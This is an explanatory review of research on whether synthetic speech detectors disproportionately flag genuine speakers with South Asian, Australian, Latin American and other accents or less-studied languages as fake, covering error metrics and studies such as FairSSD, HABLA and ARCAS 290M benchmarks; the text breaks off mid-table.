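# Do synthetic speech detectors wrongly flag speakers of underrepresented accents and languages?

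## How does a synthetic speech detector reach a verdict, and what is a wrongful flag?

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer produces, either by reading a text aloud (text-to-speech) or by altering a recording of one person to sound like another (voice conversion). Genuine speech is recorded from a human. Research papers often call synthetic speech "spoof" or "deepfake" and genuine speech "bona fide". A synthetic speech detector is a program that takes a recording and outputs a score for how likely it is to be synthetic.

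Detectors exist because cloning a voice has become easy. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) write in *ASVspoof 5* that it now takes only a few seconds of the victim's speech and public tools that require no special expertise, and that listeners can no longer tell the best forgeries from recordings of real speech. They list call centres, telephone fraud, forensics and disinformation on social media as settings for a detector. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a telephone bank that recognises customers by voice, where an attacker could feed a cloned voice straight into the line.

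A detector can mislabel synthetic speech as genuine, which is a missed fake, or genuine speech as synthetic, which is a wrongful flag. After a wrongful flag, a bank may refuse a real person's call, or other people may dismiss an authentic recording as a forgery. Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024), in *FairSSD*, found little earlier work on whether this happens more often to people whose accent, language, age or manner of speaking is rare in the recordings that detectors learn from. They use "bias" to mean a detector's tendency to label one demographic group's genuine speech as synthetic.

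### From waveform to label

*AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) describes how W2V-AASIST, a detector that many researchers use as a baseline, processes a recording. Software first converts the audio to 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and keeps only the first four seconds, so the detector's input is a list of 64,000 numbers. The last two seconds of a six-second voice message therefore don't affect the verdict. If a clip is shorter than four seconds, the software adds zeros at the end.

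The detector then turns the list into features, quantities that should differ between human and machine speech. Engineers used to design these by hand. In one baseline that Nautsch and colleagues describe, the program cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds, measures the energy at each frequency and reduces each window to 60 numbers. It then uses two statistical models, one fitted to genuine speech and one to synthetic speech, to calculate the recording's likelihood under each model. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. Other detectors work from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other, which suits neural networks built for images.

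Most strong detectors now begin with a self-supervised speech model, a large network that has learned the regularities of speech from unlabelled recordings. W2V-AASIST uses XLS-R, which has about 300 million parameters and was pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. A much smaller network, the classifier, turns that model's output into a score. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) trained 96 detectors from every combination of four pretrained models, four classifiers and six training sets, and tested each on 13 sets of recordings. The choice of pretrained model changed the average error rate by about eight percentage points, while the choice of classifier changed it by less than one. Because many detectors share a pretrained model, any unevenness in how it represents different voices could affect all of them.

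To train a detector, engineers show it clips with known labels and adjust its parameters to shrink a penalty. In *Teffic-Audio* (2026), which describes one of the most accurate current detectors, the penalty for a clip is

$$-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the detector's probability that the clip is synthetic and $y$ is 1 for a synthetic clip and 0 for a genuine one. Nothing in this procedure specifies what makes speech human. Any property that separates the two piles of clips will bring the penalty down, including an accident of how somebody recorded them.

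In the last step, the detector compares the recording's score with a threshold chosen by a person or a default setting. W2V-AASIST outputs a probability, and Zhu and colleagues label a clip synthetic when it passes 0.5. The detector in *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) also uses a threshold, though it is built on an audio language model, a chatbot-style network that accepts sound. Its score is the log of the probability the model gives to the answer "this recording is a spoof" minus the log of the probability it gives to the opposite answer, and a clip is labeled synthetic if the score exceeds 0.

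### ASVspoof

For a decade, the labelled clips have usually come from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions named for spoofing attacks on automatic speaker verification. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015), in *ASVspoof 2015*, trace the series to a special session at the 2013 Interspeech conference. The first competition followed in 2015, and the fifth, ASVspoof 5, drew 53 teams.

The organisers give every team the same labelled training clips. Teams build detectors, run them on evaluation clips and submit the scores, and the organisers calculate error rates. To test detectors on new forgeries, the organisers leave some speech generators out of the training clips. In the 2019 round, six generators supplied the synthetic training clips and eleven others appeared only in the evaluation. No speaker appears in both the training and evaluation clips.

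ASVspoof data is also widely used outside the competitions. Yadav and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all published methods trained and tested on the 2019 data. W2V-AASIST learned to tell synthetic speech from genuine speech on that data alone. Newer systems combine many sources, but three of the 19 collections used for Teffic-Audio are still ASVspoof sets. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) provides a public leaderboard of detectors on 14 test sets, four of them from ASVspoof.

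Only a small share of the clips in these sets are genuine, which bears directly on wrongful flags. The 2019 training set has 2,580 genuine clips out of 25,380, and about one in ten clips in ASVspoof 5 is genuine. A detector trained only on the 2019 set has just those 2,580 labelled examples of human speech, all in English.

### Two errors and a measure that blends them

Suppose higher scores mean "more likely synthetic", and let $t$ be the threshold. The false positive rate is the rate of wrongful flags:

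$$\mathrm{FPR}(t)=\frac{\text{genuine recordings with a score above } t}{\text{all genuine recordings}}$$

The false negative rate is the rate of missed fakes:

$$\mathrm{FNR}(t)=\frac{\text{synthetic recordings with a score of } t \text{ or below}}{\text{all synthetic recordings}}$$

Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. At some threshold $t^*$ the two meet, and their common value is the equal error rate:

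$$\mathrm{EER}=\mathrm{FPR}(t^*)=\mathrm{FNR}(t^*)$$

Papers differ in which class they call "positive". In the ASVspoof papers it is genuine speech, and a high score means that a clip is probably genuine. A "miss" there is a genuine recording that the detector rejects, which is a wrongful flag, and a "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts. Yadav and colleagues treat synthetic speech as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of genuine clips labelled synthetic, as in the formula above. Confusing this rate with the ASVspoof false alarm rate reverses the finding.

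Researchers like the equal error rate because it ranks detectors with a single number and nobody has to pick a threshold. Its weakness is $t^*$. Finding it requires a test set whose true labels are already known, and every test set has its own. A bank has one threshold, and sets it before the first call comes in. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for dropping the equal error rate as the main measure of stand-alone detectors in ASVspoof 5. Their other reason is that the two errors do not matter equally. They replaced it with a detection cost, which in the terms used here is

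$$\mathrm{DCF}(t)=\beta\cdot\mathrm{FPR}(t)+\mathrm{FNR}(t)$$

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the earlier overview of the challenge, sets out the assumptions behind the weight $\beta$. It assumes that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker, and that one recording in twenty is fake. That gives $\beta = \frac{1}{10}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1.9$, so a percentage point of wrongful flags counts nearly as much as two points of missed fakes. The organisers computed this weighted error twice for each entry, once at the threshold that suited the entry best and once at a threshold fixed beforehand.

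A detector can rank recordings almost perfectly and still misclassify many of them if the threshold doesn't suit its scores. The entry that best separated genuine from synthetic speech, from a team labelled T45, produced scores between 0 and 1. The fixed threshold was about −0.64 because it was set for a different scale, so every recording fell on the same side of it. Converting T45's scores to the expected scale with a one-line formula fixed most of the problem. Researchers call a detector calibrated when its scores have the meaning the threshold was designed for. Calibration done in the laboratory may not last. According to *WeDefense* (2026), a mismatch between training and test recordings can often destroy it.

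Such a mismatch is called domain shift, and it also hurts the ordering of the scores. Wang and colleagues reran four of the top ASVspoof 5 entries, which had equal error rates between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5. On four older ASVspoof sets and a collection of celebrity clips from the internet, 19 of the 20 equal error rates were above 10%.

Papers also report accuracy, the share of all recordings that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy weights the two error rates by the proportions of genuine and synthetic speech in the test set. On a set that holds only genuine speech, it is one minus the false positive rate. W2V-AASIST scored above 90% on the standard ASVspoof sets from 2019 and 2021, but when Zhu and colleagues gave it genuine recordings that noise-removal software had cleaned up, it labelled 82% of them synthetic.

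### What happens when one group's scores shift

An invented example shows how much the equal error rate and the rate of wrongful flags can differ. Suppose that for most speakers, the scores of genuine recordings follow a normal curve with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the scores of synthetic recordings follow one with mean +2 and the same standard deviation, and the threshold is 0. The threshold is then two standard deviations above the genuine mean, and about 2.3% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the false positive rate is 2.3%. By symmetry, the false negative rate is also 2.3%, and so is the equal error rate.

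Suppose a group of speakers shares a feature of pronunciation that raises the score of any clip containing it by 1, cloned or not. Both of the group's curves move up by 1. The genuine mean is now −1, only one standard deviation below the threshold, so 15.9% of the group's genuine recordings land above it. But the distance between the curves has not changed, so a researcher who computes an equal error rate for this group alone will find a new crossing point at 1 and report 2.3%, the same as for everyone else.

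| Speakers | Genuine mean | Synthetic mean | False positive rate at 0 | False negative rate at 0 | Group's own equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most speakers | −2 | +2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Both curves move up by 1 | −1 | +3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Only the genuine curve moves up by 1 | −1 | +2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Only the synthetic curve moves down by 1 | −2 | +1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.7% |

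If only the genuine curve moves, the false positive rate is again 15.9%, but this time the equal error rate also rises, to 6.7%. The equal error rate rises to the same 6.7% when only the synthetic curve moves down, but then the detector flags the group's genuine speakers no more often than anyone else and instead misses more fakes in that accent. In this model the equal error rate depends only on the distance between the two curves, while the rate of wrongful flags depends only on where the genuine curve sits relative to the threshold. Out of 1,000 genuine callers, the detector flags 23 in the first and last rows and 159 in the middle two.

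So a group's equal error rate can hide wrongful flags or suggest them where there are none. The direct way to measure them is to score genuine speech from each group with the same detector, apply one threshold fixed in advance for everybody, and count the recordings flagged as synthetic.

A real detector has shown a pattern close to the second row of the table. Xiao and Dang tested the larger version of VeriSpoof on speech in seven languages as part of a 16-set benchmark. At the single threshold that equalised the two error rates over the whole benchmark, it flagged 92.9% of the genuine Russian recordings, 32.2% of the Spanish and 15.4% of the Arabic as synthetic. Yet its equal error rate within each language was at most 1.95%. If the scores of the genuine Russian recordings followed a normal curve, their mean would be about one and a half standard deviations on the wrong side of the threshold.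 The smaller version, which has the same design but was trained on far less data, flagged at most 3.1% of the genuine recordings in any language. Xiao and Dang conclude that the additional data shifted the scores without making the classes harder to separate. They advise anyone deploying a detector on a new language to set its threshold using genuine speech in that language.

Studies of accent and age often don't match any single row of the table. Yadav and colleagues paired each group's genuine clips with the same batch of synthetic clips from ASVspoof 2019. Because the synthetic curve is the same for every group, a difference in equal error rate between two accents can only come from the genuine curves, as in the third row. That difference will understate the effect, since the false positive rate in the third row rose by 13.6 points and the equal error rate by 4.4. Yadav and colleagues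 also counted wrongful flags directly, at thresholds set on separate data.

Even a direct count of wrongful flags can mislead when a study reports only the difference between groups. One of the six detectors tested, which used hand-crafted features and two statistical models, had an equal error rate of 3.67% on ASVspoof 2019. On volunteers' recordings from the Common Voice collection, with thresholds carried over from ASVspoof, it flagged every genuine clip from every group, so the gap between groups was zero.

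## Are genuine speakers with certain accents flagged more often?

The best evidence that accent matters concerns South Asian speakers of English. Only one large test has counted wrongful flags by English accent, and only one of its six detectors worked on the recordings at all. That detector flagged genuine speech from South Asian women more than three times as often as from Canadian women, and from South Asian men about twice as often as from men with any other accent. The evidence for other accents is weaker, and there seems to be none for African and African American English. An accent here means a way of pronouncing a language associated with a region, a social group or a first language; a dialect also differs in words and grammar.

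### Five accents of English

In FairSSD, the large test, Yadav and colleagues drew their genuine speech from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Many volunteers also give their accent, age and sex. The English part has about 1.78 million clips, of which roughly 0.9 million had all the details the study needed. Volunteers had used more than 100 accent labels, many of them on fewer than 100 clips. Yadav and colleagues kept only the five most frequent accents (US, Canadian, British, Australian and South Asian), so the test excluded the rarest ones, which matter most to the question. All the speakers were in their twenties, the age group with the most clips. Women and men formed separate groups, with 4,900 clips per accent for women and 8,100 for men.

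Yadav and colleagues trained four of the six detectors on ASVspoof 2019 themselves and downloaded the other two already trained on it. They first tried published versions of two of the four, but these had equal error rates above 40% even on ASVspoof, apparently because an audio-processing package had changed since those versions were released.

They then set three thresholds for each detector, using only ASVspoof clips. The balanced threshold makes the rate of wrongful flags equal to the rate of missed fakes. The second threshold sets the rate of wrongful flags at 8%, and the third sets the rate of missed fakes at 8%. The detector built on wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech model, has an equal error rate of only 0.23% on ASVspoof, so its threshold has to be much lower than the balanced one to flag 8% of the genuine clips, and much higher to miss 8% of the fakes.

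The main paper lists only the gap between each group and the best-treated group. *Supplementary Material for "FairSSD"*, by Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, gives the rates themselves, which change how the gaps should be interpreted. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of wrongful flags among the ten groups (five accents, each split by sex) at the balanced threshold.

| Detector | Input | Equal error rate on ASVspoof 2019 | Lowest rate of wrongful flags | Highest rate of wrongful flags |
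|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | Waveform, large pretrained network | 0.23% | 21.5% (Canadian women) | 73.8% (South Asian women) |
| PS3DT | Spectrogram, pretrained network | 4.54% | 42.6% (Canadian women) | 83.3% (British men) |
| MFCC-ResNet | Hand-crafted features | 11.58% | 80.6% (British women) | 91.3% (Australian women) |
| TSSDNet | Waveform, small network | 1.62% | 95.1% (Canadian women) | 99.2% (Australian women) |
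| Spec-ResNet | Spectrogram, small network | 10.10% | 98.8% (South Asian women) | 99.9% (Australian men) |
| LFCC-GMMs | Hand-crafted features | 3.67% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the six detectors failed for every group. A detector that flags 98.8% of one group and 99.9% of another does not work on this kind of recording, and the difference between the groups has no practical meaning. Two of the six, Spec-ResNet and LFCC-GMMs, had equal error rates above 50% in every group, so they generally scored the volunteers as more synthetic than the actual fakes. For both, the South Asian groups had the lowest equal error rates of the five accents. Yadav and colleagues conclude that "the majority of detectors" unfairly target South Asian and Australian speakers, but that count gives broken detectors the same weight as working ones.

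Wav2Vec2-AASIST, which has the same design as the W2V-AASIST baseline, is the only one of the six whose group differences say much about a usable system. These are its rates of wrongful flags at the balanced threshold and the high one:

| Accent | Women, balanced | Women, high | Men, balanced | Men, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5% | 0.9% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| US | 29.3% | 2.3% | 27.1% | 2.7% |
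| British | 33.9% | 4.7% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| Australian | 61.5% | 3.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| South Asian | 73.8% | 27.5% | 55.1% | 6.8% |

At the balanced threshold, the detector flags only 0.23% of ASVspoof's genuine clips, but it flagged more than a fifth of the clips from Canadian women, the group with the lowest rate. At the low threshold, it flagged between 88% and 99% of each group's clips. Only the high threshold gave false positive rates that a bank might tolerate for most callers, but it still flagged more than a quarter of the South Asian women's clips, and it misses 8% of ASVspoof's fakes.

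The gap between South Asian and Canadian women was 52 points at the balanced threshold, 27 at the high one and 9 at the low one. These differences reflect the thresholds more than the speakers. If each group's scores follow a normal curve, the rates imply that the South Asian women's scores are 1.4 standard deviations closer to the synthetic end than the Canadian women's at the balanced threshold, 1.8 at the high one and 0.9 at the low one. The gap in points is smallest at the low threshold mainly because the detector flags nearly everyone there, so a detector with a 9-point gap can still reject nine in ten callers.

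A separate threshold for South Asian speakers would probably work less well than it did for VeriSpoof on Russian, where genuine and synthetic scores had shifted together. The equal error rate was 18.6% for South Asian women, against 2.3% for Canadian women. Even at the threshold that balances the two errors for South Asian women, the detector would flag 18.6% of their genuine clips and miss 18.6% of fakes. However, the fakes in this comparison came from ASVspoof and were not made to imitate the South Asian volunteers on Common Voice. If clones of those volunteers also scored higher than other fakes, a separate threshold would produce error rates below 18.6%.

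Yadav and colleagues also write that the detectors were most accurate on US English, and suggest that this is because training data contains mostly US speakers. Their tables don't support the first claim. At the balanced threshold, the rates of wrongful flags differed in ten comparisons, and US speakers had the lowest rate in only one of them, by 0.02 points. Canadians had the lowest rate among women with TSSDNet, Wav2Vec2-AASIST and PS3DT, and Australians had the lowest rate among men with TSSDNet, Wav2Vec2-AASIST and MFCC-ResNet.

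### How many people stand behind each rate?

The Australian results differ oddly between women and men. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 61.5% of the Australian women's clips, the second-highest rate among women, but 21.8% of the Australian men's, the lowest among men. TSSDNet and MFCC-ResNet flagged Australian women most often of all the women and Australian men least often of all the men. If an Australian accent sounded synthetic to these detectors, they should flag the men often too, though it's possible that the accent differs enough between the sexes to matter. A quirk of one detector is an unlikely explanation, because three detectors showed the same pattern, two of them working from the waveform and one from hand-crafted features. A simpler possibility is that something about these particular women's recordings, such as a microphone or a few unusual voices, raised their scores.

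The paper gives the number of clips in each group but not the number of speakers. A Common Voice volunteer can record any number of sentences, so 4,900 clips could come from hundreds of women or from a dozen. Yadav and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and the rates barely changed, but each repetition drew a new random sample of clips from the same pool of volunteers. A speaker who supplied a third of the pool would supply about a third of every sample. For the smallest groups, the sample was nearly the whole pool, so each repetition must have used almost the same clips.

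The size of the variation points the same way. The five rates for South Asian women at the balanced threshold had a standard deviation of 0.59 points. Anyone who draws 4,900 independent clips with a 73.8% chance of a flag should expect

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.738\times 0.262}{4900}}\approx 0.63\ \text{points}$$

which is about the same. So the repetitions measured the luck of drawing clips. They could not measure the luck of which volunteers had signed up.

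To see how much that could matter, suppose that a speaker's clips tend to share a verdict, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, and that each speaker supplied $m$ clips. The variance of the group's rate then grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

In a hypothetical case with 50 speakers, 98 clips each and $\rho=0.5$, the factor is 49.5, so the 4,900 clips carry as much information as 99 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.63 points to 4.4, and with only ten speakers it would be nearly 10. Under these assumptions, the 52-point gap between South Asian and Canadian women is too large to be explained by sampling noise in either case, but the 5-point gap between US and British women is not.

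Some evidence suggests that detectors' verdicts cluster by speaker. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, measured how much a detector's output for a clip changes across different speaker-identity contexts. Across two detectors and two datasets, misclassified clips were 29 to 52 times more sensitive on this measure than correctly classified ones. Dar and Ross argue that common training sets link particular speakers to the genuine or synthetic label, so detectors partly learn to recognize speakers. They did not study accents, but if verdicts depend this much on the speaker, estimating how often an accent is wrongly flagged requires many speakers.

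The South Asian result is better supported than the Australian one because it appears in two separate groups of speakers, women and men. With Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the South Asian group had the highest rate of wrongful flags for both sexes at all three thresholds. This doesn't show that pronunciation is the cause, since volunteers in South Asia may also record on different phones and in different rooms from volunteers in Canada.

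### Non-native speakers from Indonesia, Thailand and India

In *Detecting Spoof Voices in Asian Non-Native Speech*, Adila, Mawalim and Unoki (2024) studied how detectors trained on native English handle non-native speakers, whose accents are shaped by their first language. They give the example of an automated English test for a visa or a university place, where a candidate might use a voice generator to sound more fluent.

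Ten Indonesians and eleven Thais read sentences from online news articles in a soundproof room, recorded on four devices, which gave 7,990 genuine clips. The native speech came from ASVspoof 5, which draws on audiobook recordings, and included the same number of genuine clips and 47,940 fakes. The non-native fakes were made for the study with SpeechT5, a text-to-speech model, FreeVC, a voice converter, and WORLD, an older tool that takes speech apart and rebuilds it with altered pitch and speed. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test clips. Each detector combined one of three kinds of hand-crafted feature with one of three classifiers, and had one version trained only on native speech and another trained on both native and non-native speech.

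CatBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, gave the clearest results. The table shows its equal error rates.

| Features | Native training: native test | Native training: non-native test | Mixed training: native test | Mixed training: non-native test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 6.9% | 41.5% | 7.8% | 12.7% |
| LFCC | 10.2% | 40.1% | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| CQCC | 12.4% | 38.1% | 15.1% | 8.6% |

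Chance would give a 50% error rate, so the detectors trained on native speech were close to guessing on the Indonesian and Thai clips. Adding 14 non-native speakers to the training data cut the error on non-native speech by 29 to 30 percentage points and raised the error on native speech by 1 to 3. XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, gave similar results. The third classifier, a pair of statistical models used in ASVspoof baselines, did so badly even on native speech that its results are not very useful. In one setting its equal error rate was 100%, which would mean that it scored every fake clip as more likely to be human than any genuine clip.

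The 41.5% is an equal error rate, so it gives the rate of wrongful flags against Indonesians and Thais only at a threshold chosen after the clips were scored. At a threshold fixed in advance, the detector might flag far more or far fewer of their genuine clips. Adila and colleagues don't count wrongful flags separately, but they do mention that the statistical models labelled most clips synthetic, whoever was speaking.

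The comparison also doesn't isolate accent. The native and non-native clips differ in the speaker's first language, but also in the room, the microphones and the programs that made the fakes. A detector trained on the eight ASVspoof 5 generators may have done poorly on fakes from SpeechT5, FreeVC and WORLD whatever their accent. The mixed training data included fakes from these three programs and genuine speech from the room where the non-native speakers were recorded, so part of the 30-point improvement probably came from training on those programs and that room. Separating these effects from accent would require recording native speakers in the same room and cloning their voices with the same three programs. The 1,752 genuine non-native test clips also came from just five people.

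A study of Indian English leaves a similar doubt. For *IndieFake Dataset*, Kumar, Verma and More (2025) collected English speech by 50 Indian public figures, academics and ordinary people, mainly from YouTube, and cloned voices with commercial tools such as ElevenLabs. They trained five detectors on ASVspoof 2021 and tested them on the Indian clips and on In-the-Wild, a widely used set of English clips from the internet. All five were less accurate on the Indian clips (39% to 57%) than on In-the-Wild (58% to 76%). The equal error rate was higher on the Indian clips for three detectors but lower for the other two, so the genuine and synthetic Indian clips were not consistently harder to tell apart. Much of the drop in accuracy may come from a threshold that didn't suit the scores on the Indian clips.

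An accuracy of 43% or 57% could come from almost any mix of genuine clips wrongly flagged and synthetic clips missed. Genuine clips make up a little over 40% of the collection, so a detector that called everything genuine would score a little over 40%, and one that called everything synthetic would score a little under 60%. The genuine clips also include 790 altered copies, made by steps such as adding noise, shifting the pitch or playing the clip backwards, and 1,000 clips from no identified speaker. If a detector flags reversed speech, that isn't evidence that it wrongly flags Indian accents.

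### Accents of Spanish and Portuguese

Tamayo Flórez, Manrique and Nunes (2023) built *HABLA*, the first dataset for testing detectors on accents of Spanish, and reported errors on genuine speech separately. The dataset contains 22,816 genuine clips from 162 speakers from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela, with at least 22 speakers per country, and 58,000 fakes. They tested three versions of a detector that uses hand-crafted features and a small neural network, all trained on the English clips of ASVspoof 2019.

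On average, the English-trained detectors wrongly flagged 37.4% of the genuine Spanish clips, while the same designs trained on HABLA's Spanish clips flagged 3.9%. The paper breaks the result down by accent for one of the three versions, in which the English-trained detector flagged at least a fifth of the genuine clips in every accent and about 60% of the Colombian ones. Colombian speech was also the hardest for the Spanish-trained detectors, whose training data included Colombian speakers, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Tamayo Flórez and colleagues leave the reason open.

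The paper also says that a clip in an unknown language "may be misidentified as a genuine example", but the errors in this comparison went the other way, with detectors calling genuine clips synthetic. The result is also limited because the paper doesn't state the threshold behind these percentages or say whether the same person could appear in both the training and the test clips. If so, the 3.9% makes the Spanish-trained detectors look better than they are, because they would already have been trained on some of the voices.

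The speech in HABLA is Latin American Spanish, as Tamayo Flórez and colleagues say in their title and as later detector papers such as *HuLA* (2025) and *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) describe it. However, Zhu and colleagues list its language as English in their AUDDT toolkit and write that the W2V-AASIST baseline reaches 96% accuracy on "accented English (i.e., HABLA)". The 96% is therefore not evidence about English accents.

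This is still a good result for Spanish, since the detector, like the 2023 ones, was trained to spot fakes using only English clips. It probably did better because its underlying model was pretrained on 128 languages. But accuracy combines wrongful flags with missed fakes, and 72% of HABLA is synthetic. If Zhu and colleagues scored the whole collection, the 4% error rate amounts to about 3,200 clips. The rate of wrongful flags could then be anywhere from zero, if every mistake was a missed fake, to about 14%, if every mistake was a genuine speaker. The toolkit can calculate the rate of correct verdicts on genuine speech, which would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it for HABLA.

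The small number of speakers is also a concern in newer Spanish data. *HISPASpoof* (2025) adds Mexican and Peninsular Spanish to four of the Latin American accents, with 510 to 2,135 genuine clips for each. Each accent has only four speakers, so one unusual voice could move an accent's false-positive rate by up to 25 percentage points.

For Brazilian Portuguese, researchers have tried to use accent as evidence. Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026), in *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*, start from the observation that commercial voice generators learn from speakers of many regions at once and produce a blend that no region speaks. They compared 364 human speakers with 57 synthetic voices from eight providers, looking at sounds that vary across Brazil, such as the *r* at the end of a syllable, or *t* and *d* before an *i* sound. For each clip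 they measured how often the voice switched between regional variants, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of cases in which the voice used variant $k$. A speaker who always uses the same *r* scores 0, and one who alternates evenly between two kinds scores 1. Synthetic voices switched much more than people for *r* and for *t* and *d*, and no more than people for *s*.

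The idea risks wrongly flagging anyone whose accent is itself a blend, such as a person who grew up in one region and works in another. One of the detectors that Leite and colleagues built learns only what genuine speakers sound like and labels a voice synthetic when few of them resemble it. A genuine speaker with a rare accent is therefore more likely to be flagged unless the reference speakers include enough people who share that accent. Leite and colleagues chose their speakers from nine collections to cover several dialects, but those collections lack reliable accent labels on a large scale, and the paper gives no rate of wrongful flags for any accent.

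Leite and colleagues' detectors, trained on other Portuguese data, scored almost perfectly on the Portuguese part of MLAAD, a multilingual test set. That part contains no genuine speech, so a detector that wrongly flags every unfamiliar voice would also score perfectly. The researchers suspected that "all out-of-domain data is being classified as spoofing". They then ran tests that each held back one voice generator and one collection of human speech together. The equal error rates ranged from 6.1% to 13.4%, depending on the features.

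### Accents without a test

Zhu and colleagues count only two speech datasets in AUDDT that explicitly cover different accents, HABLA and MLAAD. They warn that this shortage could produce detectors that are biased and less effective for a global population.

No published study seems to have measured how often a detector flags genuine African English or African American English. Yadav and colleagues planned to study accents within the United States, such as Midwestern and Californian. The evidence on Indian English comes from the South Asian groups in FairSSD, whose label covers several countries and many first languages, and from the accuracy figures in IndieFake. The newest detector in FairSSD dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated its count of wrongful flags by English accent on newer detectors.

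## Are genuine speakers of less-studied languages flagged more often?

Some detectors flag genuine speakers of one language far more often than speakers of another, but the evidence doesn't show that speakers of less-studied languages are generally flagged more often. The largest comparison of wrongful flags by language covers 23 languages and one commercial detector. The detector flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish audiobook clips, and almost no genuine clips in Estonian, Finnish or Galician. Most multilingual studies instead measured the equal error rate for each language or the share of fakes that a detector caught.

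Here, a less-studied language is one that is rare in the recordings used to train detectors, as most languages are. *SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier collections of synthetic speech, 14 of which contain no languages other than English and Chinese.

### Direct counts of wrongful flags

The count comes from *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, in which Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's detector on ten public test sets, with every file unchanged and the default threshold throughout. Three of the sets contain genuine speech in many languages. HQ-MPSD, by Li, Alber and colleagues (2025), uses audiobook readings in eight languages. SpeechFake takes its genuine speech in the less-studied languages from Common Voice, the collection of volunteers' recordings that most of the detectors in FairSSD failed on. ML-ITW, by Li, Xue and colleagues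 (2026), has clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms.

The table shows the share of genuine clips that ARCAS 290M flagged. It includes languages that appear in at least two sets or have a high rate in one. A dash means the set has no test clips in that language.

| Language | HQ-MPSD (audiobooks) | SpeechFake | ML-ITW (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
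| Chinese | – | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| French | 1.4% | – | 4.6% |
| German | 0.3% | – | 4.7% |
| Hebrew | – | 0% | 0% |
| Hungarian | – | 0% | 2.7% |
| Italian | 1.5% | 0% | – |
| Korean | – | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Polish | 22.3% | – | – |
| Portuguese | 0.03% | – | 1.6% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Turkish | – | – | 6.3% |

On SpeechFake, the detector wrongly flagged speakers of less-studied languages less often than speakers of well-studied ones. It flagged 480 of about 75,000 genuine clips in English and Chinese, and 11 of about 43,000 in the other eleven languages. But most of this comparison involves different recording sources as well as different languages, because SpeechFake also uses studio and audiobook recordings for English and Chinese. Selvarajan and colleagues also don't describe the detector's training data. If it included Common Voice, which is public, the detector would easily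 classify clips from that collection as genuine.

Polish is the clear exception. It accounts for 2,203 of the 2,849 wrongful flags on HQ-MPSD, though less than a fifth of the genuine clips are Polish. The cause seems to be mostly the threshold. HQ-MPSD contains fully synthetic clips and partial fakes, in which cloned speech replaces only some of the words in a genuine recording. The detector's equal error rate over all eight languages is 0.08% when the only fakes counted are the fully synthetic clips. At the threshold that gives this rate, it would flag about 41 of the 51,715 genuine clips. Even if all 41 were Polish, that would be 0.4% of the Polish clips. A higher threshold would therefore clear nearly all the genuine Polish clips and still catch almost every fully synthetic one, but it would miss more partial fakes. Selvarajan and colleagues advise anyone using the detector in Polish to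 check its false alarms on local speech first.

The ML-ITW rates probably reflect differences between platforms more than differences between languages. Bilibili, a Chinese video site, supplied 546 of the 774 wrongful flags, and the detector flagged 12.8% of its genuine clips. At least 262 of the 490 flagged Chinese clips must have come from Bilibili, because only 228 flags came from other platforms. The Turkish rate rests on 26 flagged clips out of 412. With 180 people spread over 14 languages, a few noisy recordings of one politician could account for the Turkish rate.

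One detector's results on Russian are a poor guide to another's. The larger VeriSpoof model flagged more than nine in ten genuine Russian clips. ARCAS 290M flagged none of the 329 genuine Russian clips in ML-ITW, but it also caught only 10 of the 44 Russian fakes. The two detectors were tested on different recordings, but they erred in opposite directions, so Russian speech does not inherently look synthetic to detectors in general.

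### A rate hidden in accuracy and F1

Li, Xue and colleagues don't report wrongful flags for the detectors they tested on ML-ITW, but two of their other measures are enough to calculate them. One is accuracy. The other is the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that were correct. If $E$ is the total number of wrong verdicts and $C$ is the number of fakes caught, then

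$$F_1=\frac{2C}{2C+E}\quad\text{so}\quad C=\frac{F_1\,E}{2(1-F_1)}$$

A detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 wrongly flagged 17,710 of the 18,168 genuine clips in ML-ITW, as calculated from its accuracy and F1 score. Its accuracy of 27.01% means it misjudged 17,904 of the 24,529 clips. Combined with its F1 score of 40.79%, this implies that it caught 6,167 of the 6,361 fakes and missed 194, so the other 17,710 errors were genuine clips flagged as fake.

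Li, Xue and colleagues trained the same design, XLS-R with the AASIST classifier, on eight collections. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

| Training set | Equal error rate | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
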